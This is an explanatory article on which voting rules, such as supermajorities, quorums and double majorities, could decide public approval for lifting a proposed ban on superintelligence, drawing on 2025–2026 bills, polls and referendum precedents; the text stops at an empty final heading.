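# Supermajorities, quorums and double majorities as thresholds for approving superintelligence

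## The demand for public buy-in and the parts of a voting rule

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building it within the coming decade. Some of their critics want a prohibition that stays in force until the public agrees to lift it. Democracies have long used special voting rules for major decisions. Some constitutions require a two-thirds vote for an amendment, some referendum laws void a result if turnout is too low, and some federations require a majority of regions as well as of voters. There is no settled view on which of these rules would suit a vote on superintelligence, and the choice matters more than usual because a decision to build it may be impossible to undo.

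### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand for public buy-in comes from the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in".

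The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the appeal, is a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), its release on the launch, lists signatories who agree on little else, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The Statement has gathered more than 70,000 signatures, some of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

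The Statement's prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so public buy-in is necessary but not sufficient for lifting it. A public vote built on the Statement would work as a veto. Voters could keep the ban in force even if every scientist advised lifting it, but they could not end it while scientists still disagreed about safety. The Statement does not specify which condition should come first, but the order matters because people voting before a scientific consensus would be deciding whether to approve something whose safety experts still dispute.

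The text does not specify a vote, a required share of the public or a body to judge whether there is public buy-in. "Strong" suggests more than a bare majority, but 55 per cent and 90 per cent would both fit the word. "Public" could mean the citizens of the country where a company wants to build the system, or of every country the system might affect.

FLI's launch release contains hints about public buy-in but no threshold for it. Bengio wanted the public to have "a much stronger say" in decisions that shape the collective future, which could mean a referendum, a parliamentary vote or a consultation. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it approved, and added that FLI had done so. He was referring to an opinion poll of Americans, and based on that poll Hardin wrote that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public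 buy-in. FLI thus treated a survey in one country as evidence that buy-in was absent, but did not say in the release whether a survey could also show that it was present. Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and as a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description covers only the scientists' condition, not the public's.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, quoted both conditions in the opening pages of a draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres (U.S. Senate, 2026), citing them as the view of Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders. If he had made "strong public buy-in" a legal test for ending a ban, a court or an agency would have had to decide what it meant.

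### Two bans proposed in 2026

Sanders later proposed a ban on superintelligence itself, introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House the next day. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. Neither bill is close to becoming law. The American bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government does not support it (Stan, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, 2026). It is also a private member's bill, a type that very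 rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

The American bill combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence. The House bill generally defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. Developers could then deploy advanced systems with federal approval. The sponsors call the superintelligence ban permanent in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, says the new agency would supervise the destruction of any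 superintelligence and describes no procedure for permitting one.

A ban that a statute calls permanent lasts only until the legislature changes the law. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that reversing the ban would require Congress to act again, as with any federal law that the courts leave standing. The public would take part as it does in all legislation, by electing the people who vote. Sanders said when he announced the bill that the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future". But the sponsors' summary includes no public vote, and the US Constitution provides no procedure for a national referendum.

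Sobel's bill began as the campaign group ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which is stricter than the American summary in several ways. Developing a superintelligent system, whether intentionally or recklessly, would carry a sentence of up to life in prison, and a company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Intending to produce benefits would be no defence. The draft would take effect three months after becoming law, and it has no expiry date, no licence for an approved system and no public vote. Ministers could, with Parliament's approval, add to the list of dangerous capabilities that the Act restricts, but they could not exempt a superintelligent system.

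The draft covers systems that "can cause serious damage" to national security because they are able to defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A developer with strong evidence of control might still argue that its system cannot do such damage and so falls outside the definition. A judge or jury would then decide that question on safety alone. Otherwise Parliament would have to repeal the law, which in the Commons normally takes a simple majority of the MPs voting. Parliament could choose to hold a referendum first, as it has on other subjects, but it would have to pass a separate Act to do so.

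Both bills would also commit their governments to seek a worldwide ban. If a treaty established one, a country that wanted to lift its own ban would have to leave the treaty or get other states to agree to change it. ControlAI's draft lists what the treaty should provide for, including inspections and measures to induce other countries to join, but the list has no provision for ending the prohibition.

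A ban without an exit clause can still be lifted by a vote. Under either bill, representatives could lift it through the ordinary process for passing laws, at a time chosen by the government or the legislature. A legislature elected on other issues could therefore remove the ban with a narrow majority, whatever the public thought. Anyone who finds that requirement too weak for such a large step would need to write a different voting rule, which has six parts to specify.

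### The parts of a voting rule

The running example is a country with 100 million eligible voters, 60 million of whom vote on the question "Should the government lift the prohibition on developing superintelligence?"

The question comes first because it determines what a yes vote permits. Here a yes lifts the ban for every developer. A narrower question could ask about one named system from one company. Either way, the ballot paper or the law behind it needs a definition of superintelligence, and the proposals of 2025 and 2026 do not share one. FLI's Statement concerns systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The American bill, according to its sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could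 destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary had also included AI that only matched humans across a broad range of domains. Sobel's test is whether a system threatens national security, and it does not compare the system with humans. A system that beats people at most but not all kinds of mental work, and that could not threaten a government, would be illegal under the American bill, legal under the British one and arguably outside the Statement. Voters who approved "superintelligence" with one definition in mind could therefore be surprised by what they had permitted under another.

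The default is what happens if the proposal fails to reach its threshold. In the example, the ban stays. The default need not favour caution. If a country without a ban votes on whether to introduce one, the default is continued development. The US and the UK are in this position while their bills are pending.

A voting rule also needs a denominator, the number against which officials measure the yes votes. This can be the votes cast or the whole electorate. If 60 million of 100 million eligible voters take part, a simple majority of the votes cast is just over 30 million, or about 30 per cent of the electorate. A majority of the whole electorate would be just over 50 million, or about 83 per cent of those who voted. The threshold also depends on how the law treats blank papers. If 2 million of the 60 million hand in blank papers and the law counts only valid votes, a simple majority falls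 to just over 29 million.

The required share usually gets the attention. Raising it from one half to 60 per cent of the votes cast increases the number of yes votes needed from just over 30 million to 36 million, and raising it to two-thirds increases the number to 40 million. The denominator can matter more than the share. At this turnout, a bare majority of the electorate is harder to reach than two-thirds of the votes cast.

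Rules also differ in the units they count. Most referendums count people, but a rule may also count regions or states, or count states alone. Suppose a country has ten regions with 6 million votes in each, and the yes side wins 5 million votes in each of four regions and 2 million in each of the other six. It has a majority of the people, with 32 million of the 60 million votes, but has lost six of the ten regions.

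The last part of a voting rule is the number of votes held. A single vote settles the question by public opinion on one day. A law can instead require the proposal to win twice, perhaps some years apart. If the proposal then received 31 million yes votes in the first round and 29 million in the second, on the same turnout, the ban would stay in place.

Of the six parts, the Statement fully specifies only the default. It gives the subject of the question but not its exact wording, and "strong" suggests a high share without setting one. Most voting rules in constitutions and referendum laws are particular settings of these parts and have established names.

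| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More yes votes than no votes | Just over 30 million yes votes |
| Supermajority | A required share of the votes cast that is higher than one half | 36 million yes votes at 60 per cent, 40 million at two-thirds |
| Turnout quorum | A minimum share of eligible voters who must vote for the result to count | At 50 per cent the result counts, since 60 million people voted |
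| Approval quorum | A minimum share of all eligible voters who must vote yes | 40 million yes votes at 40 per cent |
| Double majority | A rule that a proposal must win two counts at once, usually of people and of regions or states | Just over 30 million yes votes, and a win in six of the ten regions |
| Qualified majority | The rule in the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote: 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population | No equivalent, because each minister votes for a whole state and turnout plays no part |
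| Blocking minority | The smallest group able to stop a proposal under a given rule | 30 million no voters under a simple majority, just over 20 million under two-thirds |

The two-thirds supermajority and the 40 per cent approval quorum both require 40 million yes votes, but only because turnout is 60 per cent. If 80 million people voted, the supermajority would require more than 53 million yes votes and the quorum would still require 40 million.

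Entrenchment means making a law harder to repeal than it was to pass. A legislature that adopted the superintelligence ban by a simple majority and required two-thirds of the voters to lift it would entrench the ban. A higher threshold for lifting the ban makes voters less likely to approve an unsafe system but more likely to refuse a safe one, so whether entrenchment is wise depends on which mistake one fears more.

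Option value is the benefit a country gains by waiting for information before taking an irreversible step. If researchers expect to finish a decisive safety test in two years, an electorate that refuses now can still approve after seeing the result.

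## Which side must reach the threshold

Any threshold above one half favors the default. Suppose that, of the 60 million voters in the running example, 35 million want to lift the ban on superintelligence and 25 million want to keep it. The ban would end under a simple majority but stay under a two-thirds rule, because the yes side would be 5 million votes short. The no side doesn't need two-thirds of the vote to keep the ban. Critics of supermajorities object that a two-thirds rule weighs votes unequally, since each no vote cancels two yes votes.

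### May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May worked out exactly what a group gives up when it departs from simple majority. He considered a group choosing between two options, in which each member votes for one, votes for the other or abstains, and set four conditions for a voting rule:

- **Decisiveness:** the rule gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes. A tie counts as a result.
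- **Anonymity:** the result depends on how many people vote each way and not on who they are.
- **Neutrality:** the rule treats both options alike. If every yes voter switched to no and every no voter switched to yes, the result would reverse.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if yes is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards yes, then yes wins.

May proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. If the totals are equal, swapping every vote leaves them unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. Positive responsiveness then means that one extra yes vote breaks the tie in favour of yes, and that further yes votes keep yes ahead. By neutrality, the same holds for no.

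A two-thirds rule violates neutrality but satisfies the other three conditions. With 35 million yes votes and 25 million no votes, the ban stays. Neutrality requires the result to reverse if everyone switches sides, but with 25 million yes votes and 35 million no votes, the ban still stays.

A rule that requires two-thirds for either side to win, and otherwise declares a tie, is formally neutral but breaks positive responsiveness. A vote of 35 million to 25 million is a tie under this rule, and one more yes vote leaves it a tie. The rule also isn't neutral in practice, because companies either may or may not build superintelligence, so existing law decides the matter during a tie. Simple majority has this weakness only when the votes are exactly equal.

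The theorem does not show that neutrality is desirable. Someone who thinks approving an unsafe system is much worse than refusing a safe one has a reason to want a rule that favours refusal.

### The chance of being outvoted

The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor gave a different argument for simple majority in 1969. Rae imagined a person choosing a voting rule for a group without knowing which proposals will come up. That person wants to avoid backing a proposal that fails or opposing one that passes. Taylor proved Rae's conjecture that simple majority minimizes the combined chance of these outcomes if each member decides independently and is equally likely to back or oppose a proposal.

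For example, in a committee of three where each member independently backs half of all proposals, a member loses under simple majority only when both colleagues disagree, which happens one time in four. If every proposal needs all three votes, a member who opposes a proposal never loses, but one who backs it loses three times in four because either colleague can block it. The overall chance of losing is therefore three in eight.

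The result assumes that both disappointments are equally bad. Many people would reject that assumption for superintelligence because they think an unsafe system could kill everyone. The result also assumes that people cannot predict which side they will be on. Someone who expects to oppose most changes will lose less often under a high threshold. If the vote on superintelligence is in the distant future, this second assumption is plausible for many people, since their answer would depend on evidence that does not exist yet. It does not fit people who have already decided that nobody should ever build superintelligence.

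### How the starting point changes the result

A high threshold favours caution only if the law already bans building superintelligence. Suppose 33 million voters want to allow it, 27 million want to forbid it, and any change in the law needs two-thirds. If a ban is in force, it stays, because its opponents are 7 million votes short. If there is no ban, development continues, because the people who want one are 13 million votes short.

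The US and the UK have no ban on superintelligence, so supporters of a ban must win the votes. The Statement on Superintelligence would shift that burden to the people who want to build it, because it requires public buy-in for lifting the prohibition but sets no equivalent condition for imposing it. The Future of Life Institute can defend this difference only by arguing that not developing superintelligence is the right default.

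### What the polls show

Polls are a rough guide to whether either side could reach a high threshold. FLI's campaign relied on a survey of 2,000 US adults, which ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and had a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to the pollster Bryson Gillette's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents received a definition of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", heard that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and rated possible benefits and risks.

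The pollster classed 64 per cent of adults as "not bought in", meaning they thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. It classed 16 per cent as "ambiguous" and 16 per cent as "bought in". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) contrasts the 64 per cent with the 5 per cent who wanted development "as quickly as possible". If the comparison also included people who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, the balance would be 64 to 16.

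In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill by Sanders and Casar. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it, and support among Republicans was 63 per cent. The poll covered the whole bill, including its temporary pause on advanced AI, so the result does not measure support for the superintelligence ban alone.

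Public First, a London research firm, polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. The firm asked about AI in general, and respondents chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI was already good enough, and continuing it to gain significant benefits. The Ukrainian outlet Irtafax (2026) reports that between 45.1 and 50.8 per cent chose a pause, depending on the country, and between 30.6 and 39.8 per cent chose to continue. Support for a pause was highest in the UK and lowest in Germany, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. In the US, 48 per cent of 2,064 adults chose a pause, 31 per cent chose continuing and 22 per cent did not know, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

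The options offered also affect the result. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10–11 June 2026, according to its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Respondents preferred binding safety standards to a ban by 66 per cent to 21, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. They preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63 per cent to 17.

The table treats each US result as a vote on a ban or pause and leaves out people who did not choose a side.

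| Poll | For a ban or pause | Against | Share of those who chose a side | Reaches two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025: not bought in against bought in | 64% | 16% | 80% | Yes |
| Data for Progress, 2026: the Sanders–Casar bill | 68% | 25% | 73% | Yes |
| Public First, 2026: pause or continue (US) | 48% | 31% | 61% | No |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026: temporary ban or no rules | 63% | 17% | 79% | Yes |
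| AI Policy Institute, 2026: ban or safety standards | 21% | 66% | 24% | No |

The denominator matters as much as the wording. If a pause needed the support of half of all respondents in the Public First poll, it would fail in Germany and the US and pass in the UK by less than a point. Support in Canada, France and Spain was between the German and British figures. Support for continuing was below 40 per cent in every country. Neither side would win in Germany or the US, so development would continue there unless a ban was already in place.

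The result changes if only people who chose a side are counted. The ranges that Irtafax reports imply that the pause's share would then be between 53 and 62 per cent in all six countries, enough to win under a simple majority but not under a two-thirds rule.

### Support for a ban and support for lifting one

These polls do not measure how many people would vote to lift a ban. In FLI's survey, 64 per cent did not support developing superhuman AI now: 30 per cent thought it should never be developed, and 34 per cent would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports this split; its publisher has received donations from FLI.

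Once scientists broadly agreed on safety, as the Statement requires, the 34 per cent might have what they had asked for. If they all joined the 16 per cent already in favour, the vote would be 50 to 30, or 62.5 per cent of those with a definite position. That would meet a 60 per cent threshold but not a two-thirds one, so the 16 per cent whose position is ambiguous could decide the vote. The same survey can therefore be read as evidence that the public overwhelmingly opposes superintelligence, or that it might approve it by a large margin after a scientific consensus.

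The estimate may overstate support for the yes side. In the same survey, one adult in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, so an announcement by scientists would not persuade everyone who had asked for confirmation. A better-informed public might not be more favourable either. Of the adults who knew most about what current AI can do, 72 per cent were not bought in, compared with 49 per cent of those who knew least.

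Another Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered US voters, from late September 2026, found that 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Some of the opposition probably rests on that belief, so a convincing demonstration of control could reduce it. The question named companies, so it does not measure opinion of a project under public control.

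A poll that directly measured support for lifting a ban would describe the scientific consensus and the proposed safeguards, and then ask whether the government should allow development, which none of these surveys did.

### The dispute over the default

The main argument for making non-development the default is that people who would create a serious risk for others should first have to get their consent, rather than being free to proceed until opponents organise a majority against them. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent. In the Public First poll, between 55 and 65 per cent of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. These answers measure public fear and are not scientific estimates, as Irtafax notes. But people may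 refuse consent even if their fear is mistaken, just as a patient can refuse an operation that the surgeon considers safe.

Drug regulation is a precedent for this default, since a company must show that a drug is safe before selling it. Almost three-quarters of adults in FLI's survey wanted AI to be regulated like pharmaceuticals. However, the precedent supports the Statement's scientific condition better than its public one, because regulators approve drugs on evidence rather than by public vote.

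Opponents of this default reply that waiting also harms people who have not agreed to it. If superintelligence could cure diseases, some patients would die during a ban that a minority of voters had kept in place. In FLI's survey, 58 per cent thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A country's voters could also refuse superintelligence at home and still face the risks of a system built abroad. Nearly half of Donald Trump's voters in the Public First poll thought the US should not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks.

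Supporters of a ban can answer that development in other countries is a reason for a treaty, which both the American and the British bills would seek. Digi24 reports that in several of the six countries, a majority would accept falling behind other countries in return for a safer approach. The argument about patients is harder to answer and depends on how likely the benefits are, how long the ban lasts and whether less dangerous AI could produce the same cures.

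The case for freedom to build starts from the principle that people in a free society may do what the law does not forbid. On this view, the state must justify a prohibition, so the people who want one should have to reach the threshold. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, argues that a majority's dislike of a product does not justify taking it away from the people who want it. He imagines a town, 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, whose residents vote on whether the Muslims may build a mosque. They would probably refuse, and he thinks this shows what goes wrong when a majority can vote on everything a minority builds. He notes that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, although many others think AI will make society worse.

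Masley is writing mainly about current models and data centres. He makes an exception for existential risks, which he says citizens "never signed up" for. He writes that people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can obtain nuclear weapons, and he extends similar reasoning to technologies that could make extremely powerful weapons easy to get. His argument for freedom therefore supports a permissive default for chatbots but is compatible with a restrictive one for superintelligence. Unlike the mosque, a system that could defeat a country's armed forces might put everyone's lives at risk.

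The case for non-development thus depends on how dangerous the banned systems are. It is strong for a system that could overpower a government, but much weaker for one that merely beats people at most kinds of office work, which the American bill could also cover. A wide definition combined with a high threshold for lifting the ban would let a minority of voters keep useful and fairly safe systems illegal. Legislators who want a high threshold therefore have a reason to write a narrow definition.

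### Who sets the threshold

Whoever sets the threshold may decide the result. If 62.5 per cent of voters would approve superintelligence after a scientific consensus, a legislature that opposed it could block it by requiring two-thirds, and one that supported it could get it approved by requiring 60 per cent. Setting the threshold early reduces this problem. Polls have not yet measured support for lifting a ban under the Statement's conditions, so nobody can reliably choose a number to get a particular result. This uncertainty is close to the one in Rae's argument, and it will shrink as a vote approaches and pollsters ask more specific questions.

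The size of the majority that sets the threshold also matters. Suppose voters adopt a ban by 31 million votes to 29 million, and the same measure requires a two-thirds vote to lift it. Ten years later, 39 million of 60 million voters vote to lift the ban and lose, so a narrow majority has bound a much larger one. Such entrenchment protects a decision against a brief change of mood or an expensive campaign by the companies that stand to gain, but it can also protect a mistake that people who were too young to vote the first time have to live with.

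An ordinary statute often cannot stop a later legislature from removing a threshold. The UK's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required the votes of two-thirds of all MPs for an early election, except after a vote of no confidence. In 2019 the government could not get two-thirds, so Parliament passed a separate Act by simple majority to hold the election. Parliament could bypass a law requiring a two-thirds vote in a referendum to end a superintelligence ban in the same way. A later Congress could also repeal such a law in the US, where only a constitutional amendment could reliably protect the threshold.

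In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative could win enough votes under that rule to replace it. People in their model prefer different thresholds because they differ in how often they expect to want change. Suppose 33 million of the 60 million voters want a two-thirds rule for lifting the superintelligence ban and 27 million want a simple majority. Simple majority is not self-stable here, because the 33 million can vote to replace it. Their opponents would then need 40 million votes to change it back.

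Self-stability shows whether a rule will last but is little guide to whether it is fair. High thresholds pass the test easily because a proposal to change them must meet the same threshold as any other proposal. A unanimity rule would survive as long as one voter preferred it. Barberà and Jackson also studied constitutions that use one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules. A superintelligence law could do the same, requiring 60 per cent of the votes to lift the ban and two-thirds to change the 60 per cent threshold.

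California came close to voting on a related safeguard. A simple majority can pass any statewide measure there, including one that requires two-thirds for later measures. The state legislature proposed a constitutional amendment, ACA 13, to change this. Under it, an initiative that raised the threshold to 67 per cent would itself have needed 67 per cent, as KEYT's *Legislature approves voter initiative protection amendment to California Constitution* (2023) explains. Barberà and Jackson's test is whether an existing rule could survive a vote, whereas ACA 13 would have required a new rule to pass by the threshold it set for later measures.

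Californians never voted on it. The legislature first moved it from the 2024 ballot to the 2026 one, according to Ballotpedia's *California 2026 ballot propositions* (2026). On 25 June 2026 legislators withdrew it through the California Legislature's *Assembly Constitutional Amendment No. 21* (2026), which passed the Assembly 71 to 0 and the Senate 35 to 0, according to CalMatters' *ACA 21* (2026). The withdrawal was part of a deal over taxes. Business and taxpayer groups had gathered enough signatures for an initiative on local taxes, and Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders offered a narrower amendment in its place, Harvey reported for California Black Media.

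The narrower amendment, which reached voters as Proposition 43, would have required a two-thirds vote for every new local special tax, meaning a tax for a specific purpose. Under the existing rules, a special tax needs two-thirds if local officials propose it but only a simple majority if citizens do. Los Angeles's tax on sales of expensive property won 58 per cent in 2022 as a citizens' measure and would have failed under the proposed rule, according to CalMatters' *Prop. 43 would make special taxes harder to pass* (2026). A superintelligence law would have to avoid the same loophole, or the side that wants change could lower the threshold by choosing who proposes it.

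Proposition 43 needed only a simple majority, but voters rejected it on 3 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Proposition 43 rejected by California voters, AP projects*. It had 45.1 per cent in the partial count in KCLU's *California gives props a thumbs up...or down* (2026). Even if voters had already approved ACA 13, it would not have applied to Proposition 43, because it covered only constitutional amendments proposed by citizens. Legislators could still have raised a threshold with the support of a simple majority of voters.

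Voters in other states have also resisted higher thresholds. Ohioans rejected a 60 per cent requirement for constitutional amendments in August 2023, KEYT reports. Edwards, in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process*, reports similar results from November 2026. Voters in North Dakota and South Dakota defeated a 60 per cent threshold for constitutional amendments, and voters in Utah defeated one for tax initiatives. Missourians approved an amendment that stops their legislature from requiring more than a simple majority for citizens' initiatives. These votes concerned general rules for state initiatives, and people might accept a higher threshold for one dangerous technology. Still, a campaign to entrench a superintelligence ban by referendum would have to persuade voters to limit their own future power, which voters in these states have recently refused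 to do.

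## Two-thirds and other supermajorities

Supermajority rules are common in constitutions, company bylaws and clubs, though voters in several American states have recently refused to raise their thresholds. Two-thirds is the most familiar figure, and it began as a way to make decisions easier than under a unanimity rule. The political theorist Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, traces such rules to medieval papal elections. The cardinals were supposed to choose a pope unanimously because people believed a divine spirit moved them all. When they disagreed, rival groups sometimes proclaimed rival popes. In 1179 a church council decided that the votes of two-thirds of the cardinals were enough.

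Modern constitutions use the same two-thirds fraction to make decisions harder. The rule is lenient compared with unanimity and strict compared with a simple majority. In the running example, it can overrule 20 million people, which matters to anyone who thinks nobody should face a deadly risk without consenting to it, but it can also block a proposal that almost 40 million support, which matters to anyone who starts from simple majority.

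### Supermajorities of legislators

The best-known two-thirds rules for constitutional change apply to legislators. Under Article V of the US Constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the state legislatures can ask Congress to call a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify it. The federal procedure includes no referendum (Trueblood 2024, *Referendums as Representative Democracy*).

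Amendments can fail narrowly under these rules. In 1972 Congress approved the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex, by much more than two-thirds. By the 1982 deadline, 35 states had ratified it, three fewer than needed. Schwartzberg notes that seven more votes across the senates of Nevada, North Carolina and Florida would have been enough to ratify it.

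Under Article 79 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. An absent member therefore has the same effect as a no vote. The article also forbids amendments that touch certain principles, including human dignity and democracy, however large the majority. A country that never wanted superintelligence could adopt a similarly unamendable ban, but it would then have no lawful way to act on "strong public buy-in".

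The same fraction may work differently in a referendum than in a legislature. Legislators can rewrite a bill until two-thirds of them accept it, but voters can only accept or reject the text on the ballot.

A fixed fraction can be harder to reach in a larger group. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, argue that the fractions in Article V have become harder to meet because the voting bodies have grown. Chance can push support well above its usual level in a small group, but individual differences mostly cancel out in a large one. Suppose each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of backing a proposal. A committee of nine would reach two-thirds almost half the time, an assembly of 99 about one time in ten, and an electorate of 60 million practically never.

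Real voters and legislators influence one another, which weakens the effect. Still, if a legislature copies its own two-thirds rule into a referendum law, a proposal will often be harder to pass by referendum than in the legislature, at least when support is a little below two-thirds.

### Montenegro's narrow pass

Montenegro voted on independence from its union with Serbia on 21 May 2006. Independence required turnout above half of the electorate and support from at least 55 per cent of voters, according to Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023), in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*. The European Union had set the 55 per cent threshold.

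Turnout was above 86 per cent, according to election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE/ODIHR). Independence won 230,711 votes to 184,954, or 55.5 per cent of the valid votes, according to Wikipedia's *2006 Montenegrin independence referendum*. It had a majority of almost 46,000 votes but cleared the threshold by only about 2,100.

Another 3,571 people cast blank or invalid ballots. If the 55 per cent threshold had applied to all ballots rather than just the valid ones, independence would have passed by only 131 votes.

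Parties that wanted to keep the union demanded a recount, but Serbia's president, Boris Tadić, accepted the result (RFE/RL, *Complete Vote Count Confirms Montenegro Independence*, 2006). Javier Solana, the EU foreign policy chief who had helped set the conditions, promised that the EU would respect the result (Taipei Times, 2006). Montenegro's parliament declared independence on 3 June. The threshold may have helped, because opponents could not easily dismiss a result that had passed a stricter test than a simple majority.

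If about 2,100 yes voters had voted no, independence would have failed despite a majority of more than 41,000 votes in favour. That would have been a harder test of the rule, because the government would have had to tell the majority that it had lost, and the EU would have had to defend a threshold it had set from outside.

### Florida's losing majority

Florida's constitution requires "at least sixty percent of the electors voting on the measure" to approve an amendment, according to FindLaw's *Florida Constitution*. State legislators proposed the threshold in the Florida House of Representatives' *HJR 1723* (2005). Voters adopted it in 2006 with 58 per cent of the vote, less than the new threshold, according to Ballotpedia's *List of Florida ballot measures*.

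In November 2024 Floridians voted on Amendment 4, which would have protected abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb, usually at around 24 weeks. It won just over 57 per cent of the vote, 6,070,758 to 4,548,379, but needed 60 per cent and fell about 300,000 votes short. The state's six-week ban therefore stayed in force (WUSF, 2024). Lauren Brenzel, who directed the yes campaign, complained that "a minority" had decided the outcome (News From The States, *Amendment 4 fails to get 60% required for passage*, 2024).

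The default in this case was Florida's six-week ban, an ordinary law that legislators had passed by simple majority in 2023 and that a later legislature could repeal in the same way. Voters needed 60 per cent to override it. A two-thirds rule for lifting a superintelligence ban would create the same mismatch if it were only in an ordinary statute.

A supermajority rule may delay a change without preventing it. Medical marijuana won 58 per cent in Florida in 2014 and failed, then won 71 per cent in 2016 and passed. The delay left patients who wanted marijuana without legal access for two more years. A similar delay could be useful for a superintelligence ban, since it would give scientists two more years to test the system.

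### Canada's "clear majority"

The closest precedent for the word "strong" in the Statement is a Canadian rule that sets its threshold with an adjective, where Montenegro and Florida use a number. In 1995 Quebec held a referendum on sovereignty, and 49.4 per cent voted yes on a turnout above 93 per cent. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could leave on its own authority.

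The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1998 that Quebec could not secede unilaterally. But if a "clear majority" of Quebecers voted to secede in answer to a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. The judges declined to say what share of the vote would count as a clear majority and left that decision to politicians.

Under Canada's Clarity Act of 2000, the House of Commons decides before a referendum on secession whether the question is clear, and afterwards whether the majority is clear. Members must consider the size of the majority, the turnout and any other circumstances they find relevant. If they find no clear majority, the federal government may not negotiate secession. Quebec's legislature responded the same year with a law requiring only 50 per cent of the valid votes plus one. A yes vote of 52 per cent would win under Quebec's law, but the House of Commons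 could still decide that the majority was not clear.

Leaving out the number has some advantages. A campaign cannot aim for exactly 55 per cent and stop there, and no country's future depends on 131 ballots. Members can also consider unforeseen circumstances, such as a surge of false information in the last week of the campaign.

The disadvantage is that politicians choose the standard after they know the result. Qvortrup and Trueblood consider a dispute over a standard chosen this way far more dangerous than a proposal that wins a majority but misses a threshold everyone agreed on beforehand. In Canada the House of Commons is also an interested party, because most of its members represent the provinces that Quebec would be leaving.

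"Strong public buy-in" would have the same weakness, and a mistake could do more harm than in Canada, because a clear majority there would only start negotiations, while a yes vote on superintelligence would let companies start building. Legislators could keep some of the Canadian approach's flexibility by fixing a minimum share of the vote in advance. They could not approve a system that fell short of that share, but they could still refuse one that reached it, on stated grounds such as fraud.

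### Whether any number is special

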